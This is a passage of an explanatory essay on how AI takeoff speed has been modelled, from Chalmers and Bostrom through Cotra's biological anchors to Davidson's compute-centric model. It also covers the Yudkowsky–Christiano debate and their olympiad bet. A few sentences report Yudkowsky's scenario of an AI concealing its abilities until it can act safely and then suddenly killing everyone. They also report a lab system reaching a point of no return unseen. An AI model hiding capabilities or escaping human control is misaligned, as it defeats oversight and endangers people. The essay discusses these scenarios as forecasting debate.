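He had several reasons to stop there. No one had measured how hard it is to improve a mind, and he expected even a good model to give only a handful of yes-or-no answers, with "Dunno" the most likely result of early attempts. He was already confident of a fast explosion on informal grounds, so a model that agreed with him wouldn't have changed his plans. He was more sceptical about dates. His median was 45 years earlier than Carl Shulman's, and the two were still trying to work out why. But the yes-or-no answer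 he hoped for depends on whether returns are above or below a threshold, and without numbers each side could go on believing that the returns supported its view.

### Intelligence without a unit

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers had already identified the premise missing from Good's argument. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can always build one 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answered that small differences in ability seem to have large effects, since Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing comparable. But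 this example is about designing computers, and doesn't show whether Turing could have designed a system more intelligent than himself.

Chalmers also saw that the thesis depends on the scale. Suppose three generations of machines score 100, 110 and 121, a gain of 10% each time. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 2, 2.041 and 2.083, and the thesis fails because the percentage gain shrinks. Chalmers proposed using only scales that fit our intuitions about intelligence, and he restated the argument for any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. Programming ability can be tested, but the restated argument still compares ratios of scores, so it still depends on the scale. A later critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes naming a quantity the first component of any such hypothesis, before the claim that the quantity accelerates.

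The thesis also does not specify how long a generation lasts. It could be a week or ten years, so Chalmers needed a separate premise about fast hardware to conclude that superintelligence would follow soon.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put time into the picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), with the formula

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear, and if it falls in inverse proportion, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

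The research equation has this form too, with R^λ as the optimization power and A^(β−1) as the recalcitrance. But economists can count researchers and transistors, whereas Bostrom's terms had no units. When a system improves quickly, we can't tell from the formula whether people worked hard on it or the problem was easy. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives Moore's law as an example. Chip costs may have fallen because of more effort rather than falling recalcitrance, since in many industries costs fall as cumulative production rises, and chip production had been growing exponentially.

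### Explosive growth and the last human task

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones avoided the measurement of intelligence altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) these economists treated AI as a continuation of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. For research, the model divides the work into a continuum of tasks and combines them as

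R = [∫ x(i)^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

Here x(i) is the amount of work on task i, and ρ = (σ−1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose machines K do a share f of the tasks, people L do the rest, and both spread themselves evenly. Then

R = [f^(1−ρ) · K^ρ + (1−f)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When machines do everything, f = 1 and R = K. If better technology also raises output, and investment makes the stock of machines grow in step with A, the research equation with λ = 1 gives A a growth rate proportional to A^(1−β). Growth explodes if β is below 1, which is again the condition r > 1. If machines make all goods but people still do the research, the growth rate of output rises without limit but is finite on any given date.

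The result changes if people still do even a small share of the research and σ is below 1. Then ρ is negative, so the machine term shrinks towards zero as K grows, and R approaches a ceiling of L · (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)). The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of the research the same people could do with no automation.

| Share of tasks automated | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
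| 50% | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 100 million |

A single essential task is therefore enough to prevent infinite growth if no machine can do it and nothing can replace it. Economists call the underlying effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that the sectors with the slowest productivity growth take up a rising share of spending.

The model can also reproduce the century of automation without accelerating growth that Jones describes. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year and σ is 0.5, the ceiling rises by about 4% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Hanson's side had relied mostly on precedents, and this gives it a mechanism. But the table shows that the ceiling can be too high to be reassuring. With 99% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, research effort could rise ten-thousandfold before the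 last 1% stopped it, which anyone living through it would call an explosion. The model doesn't determine the value of σ for AI research or which tasks would be automated last.

### Christiano's test

In February 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in *Takeoff speeds* a definition based on world output, which needs no scale of intelligence or list of tasks. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore involve growth of about 19% a year over four years, several times faster than the world economy has been growing.

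Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone has an extremely powerful AI, someone will have a somewhat weaker one, and the weaker AI would already transform the economy. People who expect a fast takeoff must think that the weaker systems are much less useful, or that they exist only briefly. This is a clearer disagreement than the one about whether returns are "large". It also affects what people should do now. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that anyone who expects a slow takeoff has more reason to work on steering governments and companies, and less reason to get every technical detail right in advance.

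For the research project AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo applied the test to history over longer periods, looking for cases in which output doubled without an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. In the closest case he describes, world output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. The case technically doesn't qualify, because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined. The estimates are so rough that the case is weak evidence either way.

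The test can classify a takeoff as fast even when AI output grows at a steady rate. The discussion of *a slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces as much as people do, and world output goes from 2 to 4 times human output. AI produced almost nothing four years earlier, so world output had already doubled by then and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people. Over the previous four years AI has added only about 50% to world output, so the takeoff counts as fast.

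Output also depends on which goods the index includes. Suppose AI makes half of a basket of goods ten times cheaper and leaves the other prices unchanged. The basket then costs 55% of what it did. If AI makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs about 50%. A large difference in what AI can do barely changes the total, for the same reason that one slow task holds back research in the model of Aghion and his co-authors.

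Yudkowsky objected that progress looks smooth in retrospect, once people know which quantity to plot, but that this doesn't help them while it is happening. Christiano's definition at least fixes the quantity in advance, but world output may be the wrong quantity for people who worry about losing control of AI. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that AI could bring about a point of no return well before the growth of world output speeds up. A system could work mostly on AI research inside a laboratory, without selling much to anyone. Nobody can apply the test, either, until output has doubled over four years or over one, which is too late for anyone who wanted to know how long they had to prepare.

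## How compute replaced insight as the thing to measure, 2017–2021

In 2017, Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about the ideas that AI lacked, which nobody could count. By 2020, some forecasters based their estimates of when powerful AI would arrive mainly on how much computing power a training run would use. A developer can calculate that amount before the run starts, whereas world output gives no early warning.

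### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without the human games that earlier versions had trained on. It reached a superhuman level after three days. It used a single neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, while earlier versions had used separate networks.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he remembered their 2008 debate, Hanson had doubted that an AI's overall design mattered much compared with accumulated knowledge and specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero, built by a single laboratory, discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never threatening a professional to far surpassing every human player, without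 improving their own code.

Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Foom would require one small system to outgrow the rest of the world across roughly all the tasks in the economy, and he expected any system that broad to need a complicated combination of tools. A commenter suggested that long-run data would count against this view if it showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex.

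Language models soon supplied data of that kind. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to predict the next word with a simple, general-purpose design called the transformer, and they beat many specialised programs. Kokotajlo noted in a later comment on Yudkowsky's post that many of the post's points also applied to these models. This is awkward for Hanson, but it doesn't quite vindicate Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight, because the most obvious difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 was a hundredfold increase in size.

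### Scaling laws

More computing power had not always helped. The winning entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls that nobody then had a standard way to improve a system's results by using much more compute. Wider neural networks performed little better, and deeper ones didn't work.

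By 2020, researchers could describe the gains from compute with a formula. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published "scaling laws" for language models, which relate a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the resources spent on training it. A common form is

loss = E + k · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and k and α are constants fitted to experiments. If α is 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining avoidable loss. Researchers can fit the curve on small models and extend it to larger ones, without a list of the ideas that are still missing.

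Compute had also changed more than any other input. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, Carl Shulman argued that forecasters should give compute "pride of place" because it had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few.

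But a scaling law doesn't show how low the loss must go before an AI can do a scientist's job. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster needs a target amount of compute from another source.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra took her compute targets from biology in a draft report published in 2020 by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work where she was a senior researcher. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used the same approach in 1988, when he estimated that the human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. He was nearly right about the computers, but his figure covered only running a mind, and modern neural networks take far more compute to train than to run.

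Cotra's main method estimates how much compute that training would take. It starts with a neural network comparable to the brain, which might need 10^16 operations for each second of experience, and assumes that training takes about 10^13 examples. If an example lasts one second, the total is 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 operations. If the AI has to act for an hour before it learns whether it did well, each example takes 3,600 times as much compute, and the total is about 4 × 10^32. If it has to act for a day, the total is about 10^34.

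Other anchors used the computation in one human lifetime, the size of the human genome, and all the computation animal nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility to get a probability distribution over the compute needed with 2020 algorithms. She then projected how much developers would spend on a training run, how much compute a dollar would buy, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed. The forecast date is when developers can afford the required compute.

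*Biological Anchors* gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" (roughly, AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2031. The probability rose to 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander. Cotra's calculation left out the feedback from AI progress to AI research, so it forecast when a takeoff might begin but not how fast it would go. Tom Davidson added that feedback in 2023.

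### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who had called Moore's law a red herring in 2008, thought the whole method was unsound. He held that when AI arrives depends on the available compute, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much compute a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the available compute, and he compared them to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

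Yudkowsky used electricity to illustrate the problem with predicting AI's arrival from the brain's computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and brains obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that people find the comparison plausible only because they don't know how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought.

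New methods also tend to reduce the computation required. Around 2006, someone estimated that evolution used about 10^43 operations to produce the human brain. According to Yudkowsky, gradient descent, which trains a network through many small corrections, then cut the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude compared with a blind evolutionary search. He expected more such changes before 2050, so he did not believe that the first human-level AI would be a brain-sized network trained with 2020 methods.

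Cotra's model assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption against two past systems and found the implications implausible. If it were true, researchers limited to the techniques of 2017, before the transformer, could have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute. Researchers limited to the techniques of 2006 could have reached professional level at Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

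The wide range of dates didn't reassure him, because he thought the estimates all answered the wrong question and averaging them wouldn't fix that. He also noted that the median date was about 30 years away, which matched the writer Charles Platt's joke that AI is always forecast to be 30 years away.

### The replies

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that the report was mainly useful as a bound. It estimates when one very expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable, and if someone finds a cheaper route, AI will come sooner. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument, objecting that the estimate is an upper bound only if the expensive route works. He suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. In his essay he also conceded that he couldn't consistently call the estimate both worthless and predictably too late. He argued instead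 that biology provides very little evidence about dates, and said that he expected AI sooner on other grounds.

Karnofsky would have taken the brain's 20 watts seriously if AI had kept improving as its useful power consumption rose, and if it had begun to show insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power. He thought AI had followed this pattern with computation. His answer to the analogy is fair, but it supports only a rough link between brains and machines, and Cotra's calculation needs that link to hold over many orders of magnitude.

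Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay tried to separate the contributions of hardware and software. Christiano had commissioned experiments with chess programs, which suggested that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of that compute by much more than a thousandfold. But software looked far more important for reaching the playing strength of 2015, because no practical amount of hardware would have raised the old programs to that level.

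Mark Xu's explanation was that each algorithm benefits from more compute only within a certain range. New algorithms mostly extend that range, so overall progress can follow the growth of compute even though no single algorithm would have kept up. Vanessa Kosoy asked why the relation between compute and performance should stay the same across very different algorithms, and Xu's account doesn't really explain that.

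The method has since held up better than the forecast date. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. Cotra's worst error was her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, which she said she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a transformative model to be harder.

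Alexander estimates that efficiency actually improved about 3-fold a year, compared with Cotra's 1.3-fold. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, so a target of 10^35 is twelve orders of magnitude higher. Reaching it would take about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later than the 22-year figure implies, partly because she did not expect spending on training to outgrow the economy forever. When John Crox put the newer rates into Davidson's version of the model in 2025, the predicted date moved to 2030.

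Yudkowsky was therefore right that the allowance for better algorithms was much too small and that 2052 was probably too late. He seems to have been wrong that the GPT design would soon stop yielding gains. Nobody can yet say whether the biological targets were sound.

### What each side meant by smooth

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in a series of online conversations. Christiano expected smooth progress in whatever developers are trying hard to improve. He also applied his 2018 argument, that slightly worse versions come first, to self-improvement. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it, and should already be speeding up research. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

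Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced very little power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly 80% as well as their first aeroplane. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

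He also expected regulation to keep many useful AI products off the market, and thought that a sufficiently capable AI might hide its abilities until it could act safely. In his main scenario, the world economy would grow smoothly by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both kept returning to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano argued that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could still bring a huge gain in those abilities. He expected AI companies to find such gains early because they look for them all the time. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still shows a small change in design can open up many fields at once. Christiano's argument is a good reason not to expect the same jump again, but it assumes that companies can tell which abilities to select for.

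### The wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet because they disagreed most about the last stretch before superintelligence and expected fairly similar things until then. Yudkowsky listed outcomes that seemed likelier if Christiano was right, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year or a developer spending $10 trillion on one model, but Christiano didn't expect those either. Christiano offered odds on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky, if he was right, could hardly have collected before the world was about to end.

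For their bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for secondary-school students. In November 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an AI winning gold there by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%. Christiano (2022) wrote down the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before the contest had to be capable of gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of an existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano put the probability of this at 8%, and of an AI solving the hardest problem, normally number 6, at 4%.

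The stake was credibility. Yudkowsky gave the AI a 16% chance of success and Christiano gave it 8%, so a success would count as one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor (log₂ of 16/8), while a failure would count as only about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's (log₂ of 92/84).

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold. Neither solved problem 6, so Christiano's 4% event did not happen. (DeepMind's systems had solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's rule selected problem 3 that year because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.)

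Yudkowsky won in substance, but neither model fully met the terms of the Grand Challenge, which required the AI to be open-source before the contest. Yudkowsky had called that requirement foolish in advance and stood by a probability above 16% that the capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano later pointed out on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that the bet itself had an earlier deadline, the 2025 contest. The models met both deadlines.

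Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He also thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, the question they had spent months discussing, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to extend.

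### When better algorithms need more compute

Cotra's method treats software efficiency as a multiplier that grows with time and is the same at every scale of training. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) used this framework to estimate that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues investigated where the gain came from.

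Researchers began with a small transformer and swapped out its modern components one at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted improvement of 21.7-fold over an LSTM, the older type of network that the transformer replaced, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

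They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. Cotra's rate implied a factor of only two, so Yudkowsky's test involving GPT-2 was a good one.

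Similarly, a correction to Kaplan's scaling laws makes little difference for small models but matters more for larger ones. Kaplan's group had advised developers to use extra compute mostly to train larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that training data should grow as fast as model size, a recipe named after their model Chinchilla.

Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, of which these two changes make up 88% on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolate from very small models to training runs many orders of magnitude larger, so the exact shares are doubtful. The total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that other statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress nearly tenfold, and that better data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress.

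If the finding is roughly right, the formula for effective compute has to change from

C · A(t)  to  C · A(t, C)

where A is software efficiency and t is time. The two factors are then no longer separate. Suppose that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Even if nobody invents anything, the advantage grows by about 53% a year. Someone who measures progress against the LSTM sees rapid algorithmic improvement, while someone who measures against the first transformer sees none.

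Multiplying the factors causes little error while compute keeps growing at its usual pace, because the two trends continue together. It becomes a problem when a model holds compute fixed but lets A keep growing at its historical rate, as in a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the two cases for 2017 to 2025, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With training runs fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

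This seems to make a software intelligence explosion less likely, but Forethought also gives an argument in the other direction. Larger training runs may make it possible to use algorithms that are useless at smaller scales. If the supply of chips stopped growing after a long build-out, many of these algorithms might still be undiscovered, and the historical rate would be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve. Anyone who estimates r from past data has the same problem, because some of the efficiency gains they attribute to research effort came from larger training runs.

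## Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model, 2023

In January 2023, Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, released a draft report that added the feedback missing from her calculation, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023). The model's median estimate is that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it.

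### What the model measures

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that happens in the brain. For a plumber, this includes working out what is wrong with a pipe, but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. By his definition, AI could "readily" automate a task if firms could profitably switch to AI within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task.

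World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that goes to workers, so automating 20% of tasks is worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few one-off successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

The measure covers what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson separates this "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", which is how fast AI changes the world. He thinks impact probably matters more, but he trusts his forecasts of capabilities more, because impact also depends on regulation, scarce equipment and how slowly firms reorganise. He concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure the share of tasks AI could do.

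### Distance and speed

Davidson treats takeoff as a distance to cross at some speed. The distance is the effective-compute gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do 20% of them. The speed is the growth of effective compute in the largest training run, which has three factors:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

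When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so

time = ln(gap) ÷ (growth of software efficiency + growth of computing per dollar + growth of spending)

In the report's introductory example, the weaker AI needs 10^30 operations and the stronger one 10^36, which is a gap of a million. If spending grows at 30% a year and the other two factors at 40% each, the total is 110%. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and 13.8 ÷ 1.1 gives about 13 years. (These are continuous growth rates, so 110% means multiplying by e^1.1, or about 3, every year.)

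Davidson's best guess for the real gap is a factor of 10,000, based on evidence from language-model benchmarks, animal brains and human IQ. He considers anything from ten to a hundred million plausible. He assumes that full automation requires 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's median for transformative AI. With a gap of 10,000, AI that can do 20% of tasks therefore needs 10^32.

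### How money becomes progress

Cotra extended past trends in hardware and algorithms. Davidson instead uses the research equation, so progress in both depends on research spending.

For hardware, r (the returns to research) is 5.2. Computing per dollar on graphics chips grew about 28% a year between 2006 and 2022, while cumulative spending on chip research grew 5.4% a year, and r is the first rate divided by the second. The estimate depends on the period, since 1970–2018 gives 6.7 and 2008–2018 gives 4.3.

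For software, Davidson uses an r of 1.25, on much weaker evidence. The best data on research effort that he knew of were counts of the authors of machine-learning papers. Most measurements showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming slower progress for the algorithms that would matter most, with a doubling time of 2.5 years. An r above 1 still allows a software intelligence explosion, and Davidson gives a temporary one a probability of about 65%. (Later researchers have tried to estimate this r more directly.)

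Spending follows its recent trend until "wake-up", when governments and companies notice how much advanced AI could be worth. The model sets this at the point where AI could automate 6% of tasks. After that, the inputs grow faster:

| Input | Growth rate after wake-up | What Davidson based it on |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | 22% a year | chip-makers' revenue, wartime munitions, time to build a factory |
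| Share of the world's chips in the largest training run | about 75% a year, up to a cap | growth from 2012 to 2018, reduced for engineering problems |
| Hardware research spending | 17% a year | post-war American research, recent growth at chip companies |
| Software research spending | 25% a year | slightly above the recent 20% |

Multiplying the last row by 1.25 gives software growth of 31% a year, a doubling every 2.2 years. The same arithmetic for hardware gives 88%, but only after a long delay, because the equation uses cumulative spending and new spending is at first small compared with the total from past decades. The growth rate of that total takes about eight years to rise from 5% to 10%.

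The share of the world's chips is the one input that can rise very quickly. Davidson describes a company that buys most of a leading chip-maker's output for a year and trains a model with a hundred times the previous record for compute. If the gap is only a factor of a hundred, that purchase is enough to cross it. Developers who scale up early make this scenario less likely because they leave less room for a sudden jump later.

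### From compute to tasks and back again

The model uses a set of thresholds to set the share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. With the best-guess inputs, AI can do its first tasks at 10^30 operations, 5% of tasks at about 4 × 10^30, 20% at 10^32, half at about 5 × 10^33 and all of them at 10^36.

To work out what partial automation is worth, Davidson combines tasks with the formula that Aghion and his co-authors used, in which tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. He sets ρ at −0.5, so σ is two thirds. If AI automates a share a of the tasks, total output rises by a factor between

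1/(1 − a)  and  1/(1 − a)^(1 − 1/ρ)

With ρ = −0.5, the second exponent is 3. The lower figure applies when AI only matches people's previous output on the automated tasks, so the gain comes from people moving to the remaining tasks. The upper figure applies when AI labour for the automated tasks is unlimited.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
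| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

The same formula applies to research, where "output" means the research done per year. Physical equipment also does a fixed share of the work, which neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no new equipment would multiply world output by about 6 and hardware research by about 100. In software research, compute for experiments takes the place of equipment.

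The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. Multiply software efficiency, computing per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Use the thresholds to find the share of tasks that AI can do, and check that there are enough chips to run it.
3. Calculate world output and the amount of hardware and software research, with people doing the remaining tasks.
4. Use the new research to improve hardware and software, use the new output to raise spending, and start again.

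The effects of money and automation multiply. If people double the resources going into hardware research and AI doubles what those resources achieve, research effort rises fourfold.

### One run from start to finish

Open Philanthropy's summary of the report presents the best-guess case in three stages of increasing detail. This case assumes 10^36 operations for full automation and a gap of 10,000.

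If people invest heavily but never put the AI to work, a larger share of the world's chips covers a factor of ten. The remaining factor of a thousand, or three orders of magnitude, takes about eight years at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The full model's more careful treatment of investment, including the delay in hardware research, lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. When AI also does research and other work, takeoff shortens to about five years. In this run, AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in about 2039 and all of them in 2044.

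A simple calculation shows why automation cuts the time by a factor of about 2.5. Let x be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose that without automation x falls from 1 to 0 at a constant speed of 1. Crossing the last part of the distance, from x = f to 0, then takes a time f. With automation, people concentrate on the remaining tasks and progress is 1/x times as fast, so the time is

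∫ x dx from 0 to f = f²/2

The ratio of the two times is 2/f. Takeoff begins with 80% of tasks left, so f is 0.8 and the ratio is 2.5. Most of the time saving comes near the end, when few tasks are left for people.

Davidson thinks that superintelligence would probably follow full automation within a year. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, quotes a calculation that supports this. If 20,000 researchers now double software efficiency in two years, and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work by the time of full automation, that later doubling would take four million researcher-years. A developer that trained its AI with 10^32 operations over four months could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the same computing power, and they would do that much work in about two weeks.

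That result assumes that 100 million researchers never duplicate each other's work. With the model's usual λ of 0.7, the doubling takes about six months. With λ at 0.1 it would take 85 years, so the claim about superintelligence depends heavily on the value of λ, which nobody has measured for AI researchers.

### The spread of answers

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets visitors change the inputs and see the results. Epoch AI also ran the report's Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. The procedure replaced any draw that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, because Davidson thought this was false.

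The table gives the years from 20% to 100% of tasks, counting only runs that reach 100% by 2100. The middle column repeats the analysis with a median training requirement of about 10^31 instead of 10^36. The last column gives Davidson's own estimates, which adjust for what the model leaves out.

| Percentile | Main analysis | Lower training requirement | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
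| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

The median is shorter than the best-guess run's five years for two reasons. Replacing the implausible draws lowers the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. The analysis also allows that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI may already be doing much of that research when it reaches 20% of tasks overall. Counting from 20% to 100% of research tasks instead gives a median of 4.3 years.

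The training requirement for full automation affects the length of takeoff most, followed by the effective-compute gap. The next most influential parameters are λ, the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, and how strongly unautomated tasks hold research back. A smaller training requirement speeds up takeoff because it leaves less room for a large effective-compute gap. Developers would also reach 20% automation sooner, while they were still using a small share of the world's chips and could scale up quickly.

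If the training requirement stays fixed, however, a slower takeoff comes with earlier full automation, because a wider gap means that AI starts helping with research sooner. When Davidson varied the gap in this way, making takeoff two years shorter delayed full automation by three years. Davidson's rule holds only if whatever widens the gap has no other effects. For example, widening the gap to ten million while also tightening bottlenecks (ρ = −1.25) and ruling out longer thinking as a substitute for larger training runs makes takeoff slower and full automation later.

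### Continuous but fast

In 2018 Christiano argued that progress would be continuous and that takeoff would be slow. Davidson accepts that progress will be continuous but thinks a slow takeoff doesn't follow. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even without any sudden jump, and a 60% chance that it lasts less than five. Alexander, who had previously called this kind of scenario a slow takeoff, compares it to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but very steep.

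World output shows the same pattern. Ten years before full automation, its median doubling time in the simulations is 21 years. Five years before, it is 8.4 years, and one year before, it is 0.7 years. Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high, because the model has no delay between building an AI and using it.

The model also meets part of Yudkowsky's 2013 request for a common framework in which each side states its return curves. Davidson describes it as one possible quantitative version of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. People who disagree with his result can change the inputs they dispute. Kokotajlo, for example, preferred a training requirement of about 3 × 10^29 and a gap of only 100.

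Davidson's treatment of bottlenecks impressed Alexander most. In Alexander's example, a superintelligent AI designs a starship, and sceptics answer that ancient Romans with the plans for a stealth bomber would still have needed centuries to build the industries to make it. Believers reply that the AI could design robots to build the factories, and sceptics ask who would build the robots. Davidson replaces this exchange with a parameter, ρ, that sets how strongly bottlenecks limit progress. Alexander writes that bottlenecks dominate when ρ is near zero, but in Davidson's formula they dominate when it is far below zero. The parameter makes the disagreement much easier to state but doesn't settle it, because Davidson chose his value of −0.5 from economic evidence that he considers only weakly relevant to AI research.

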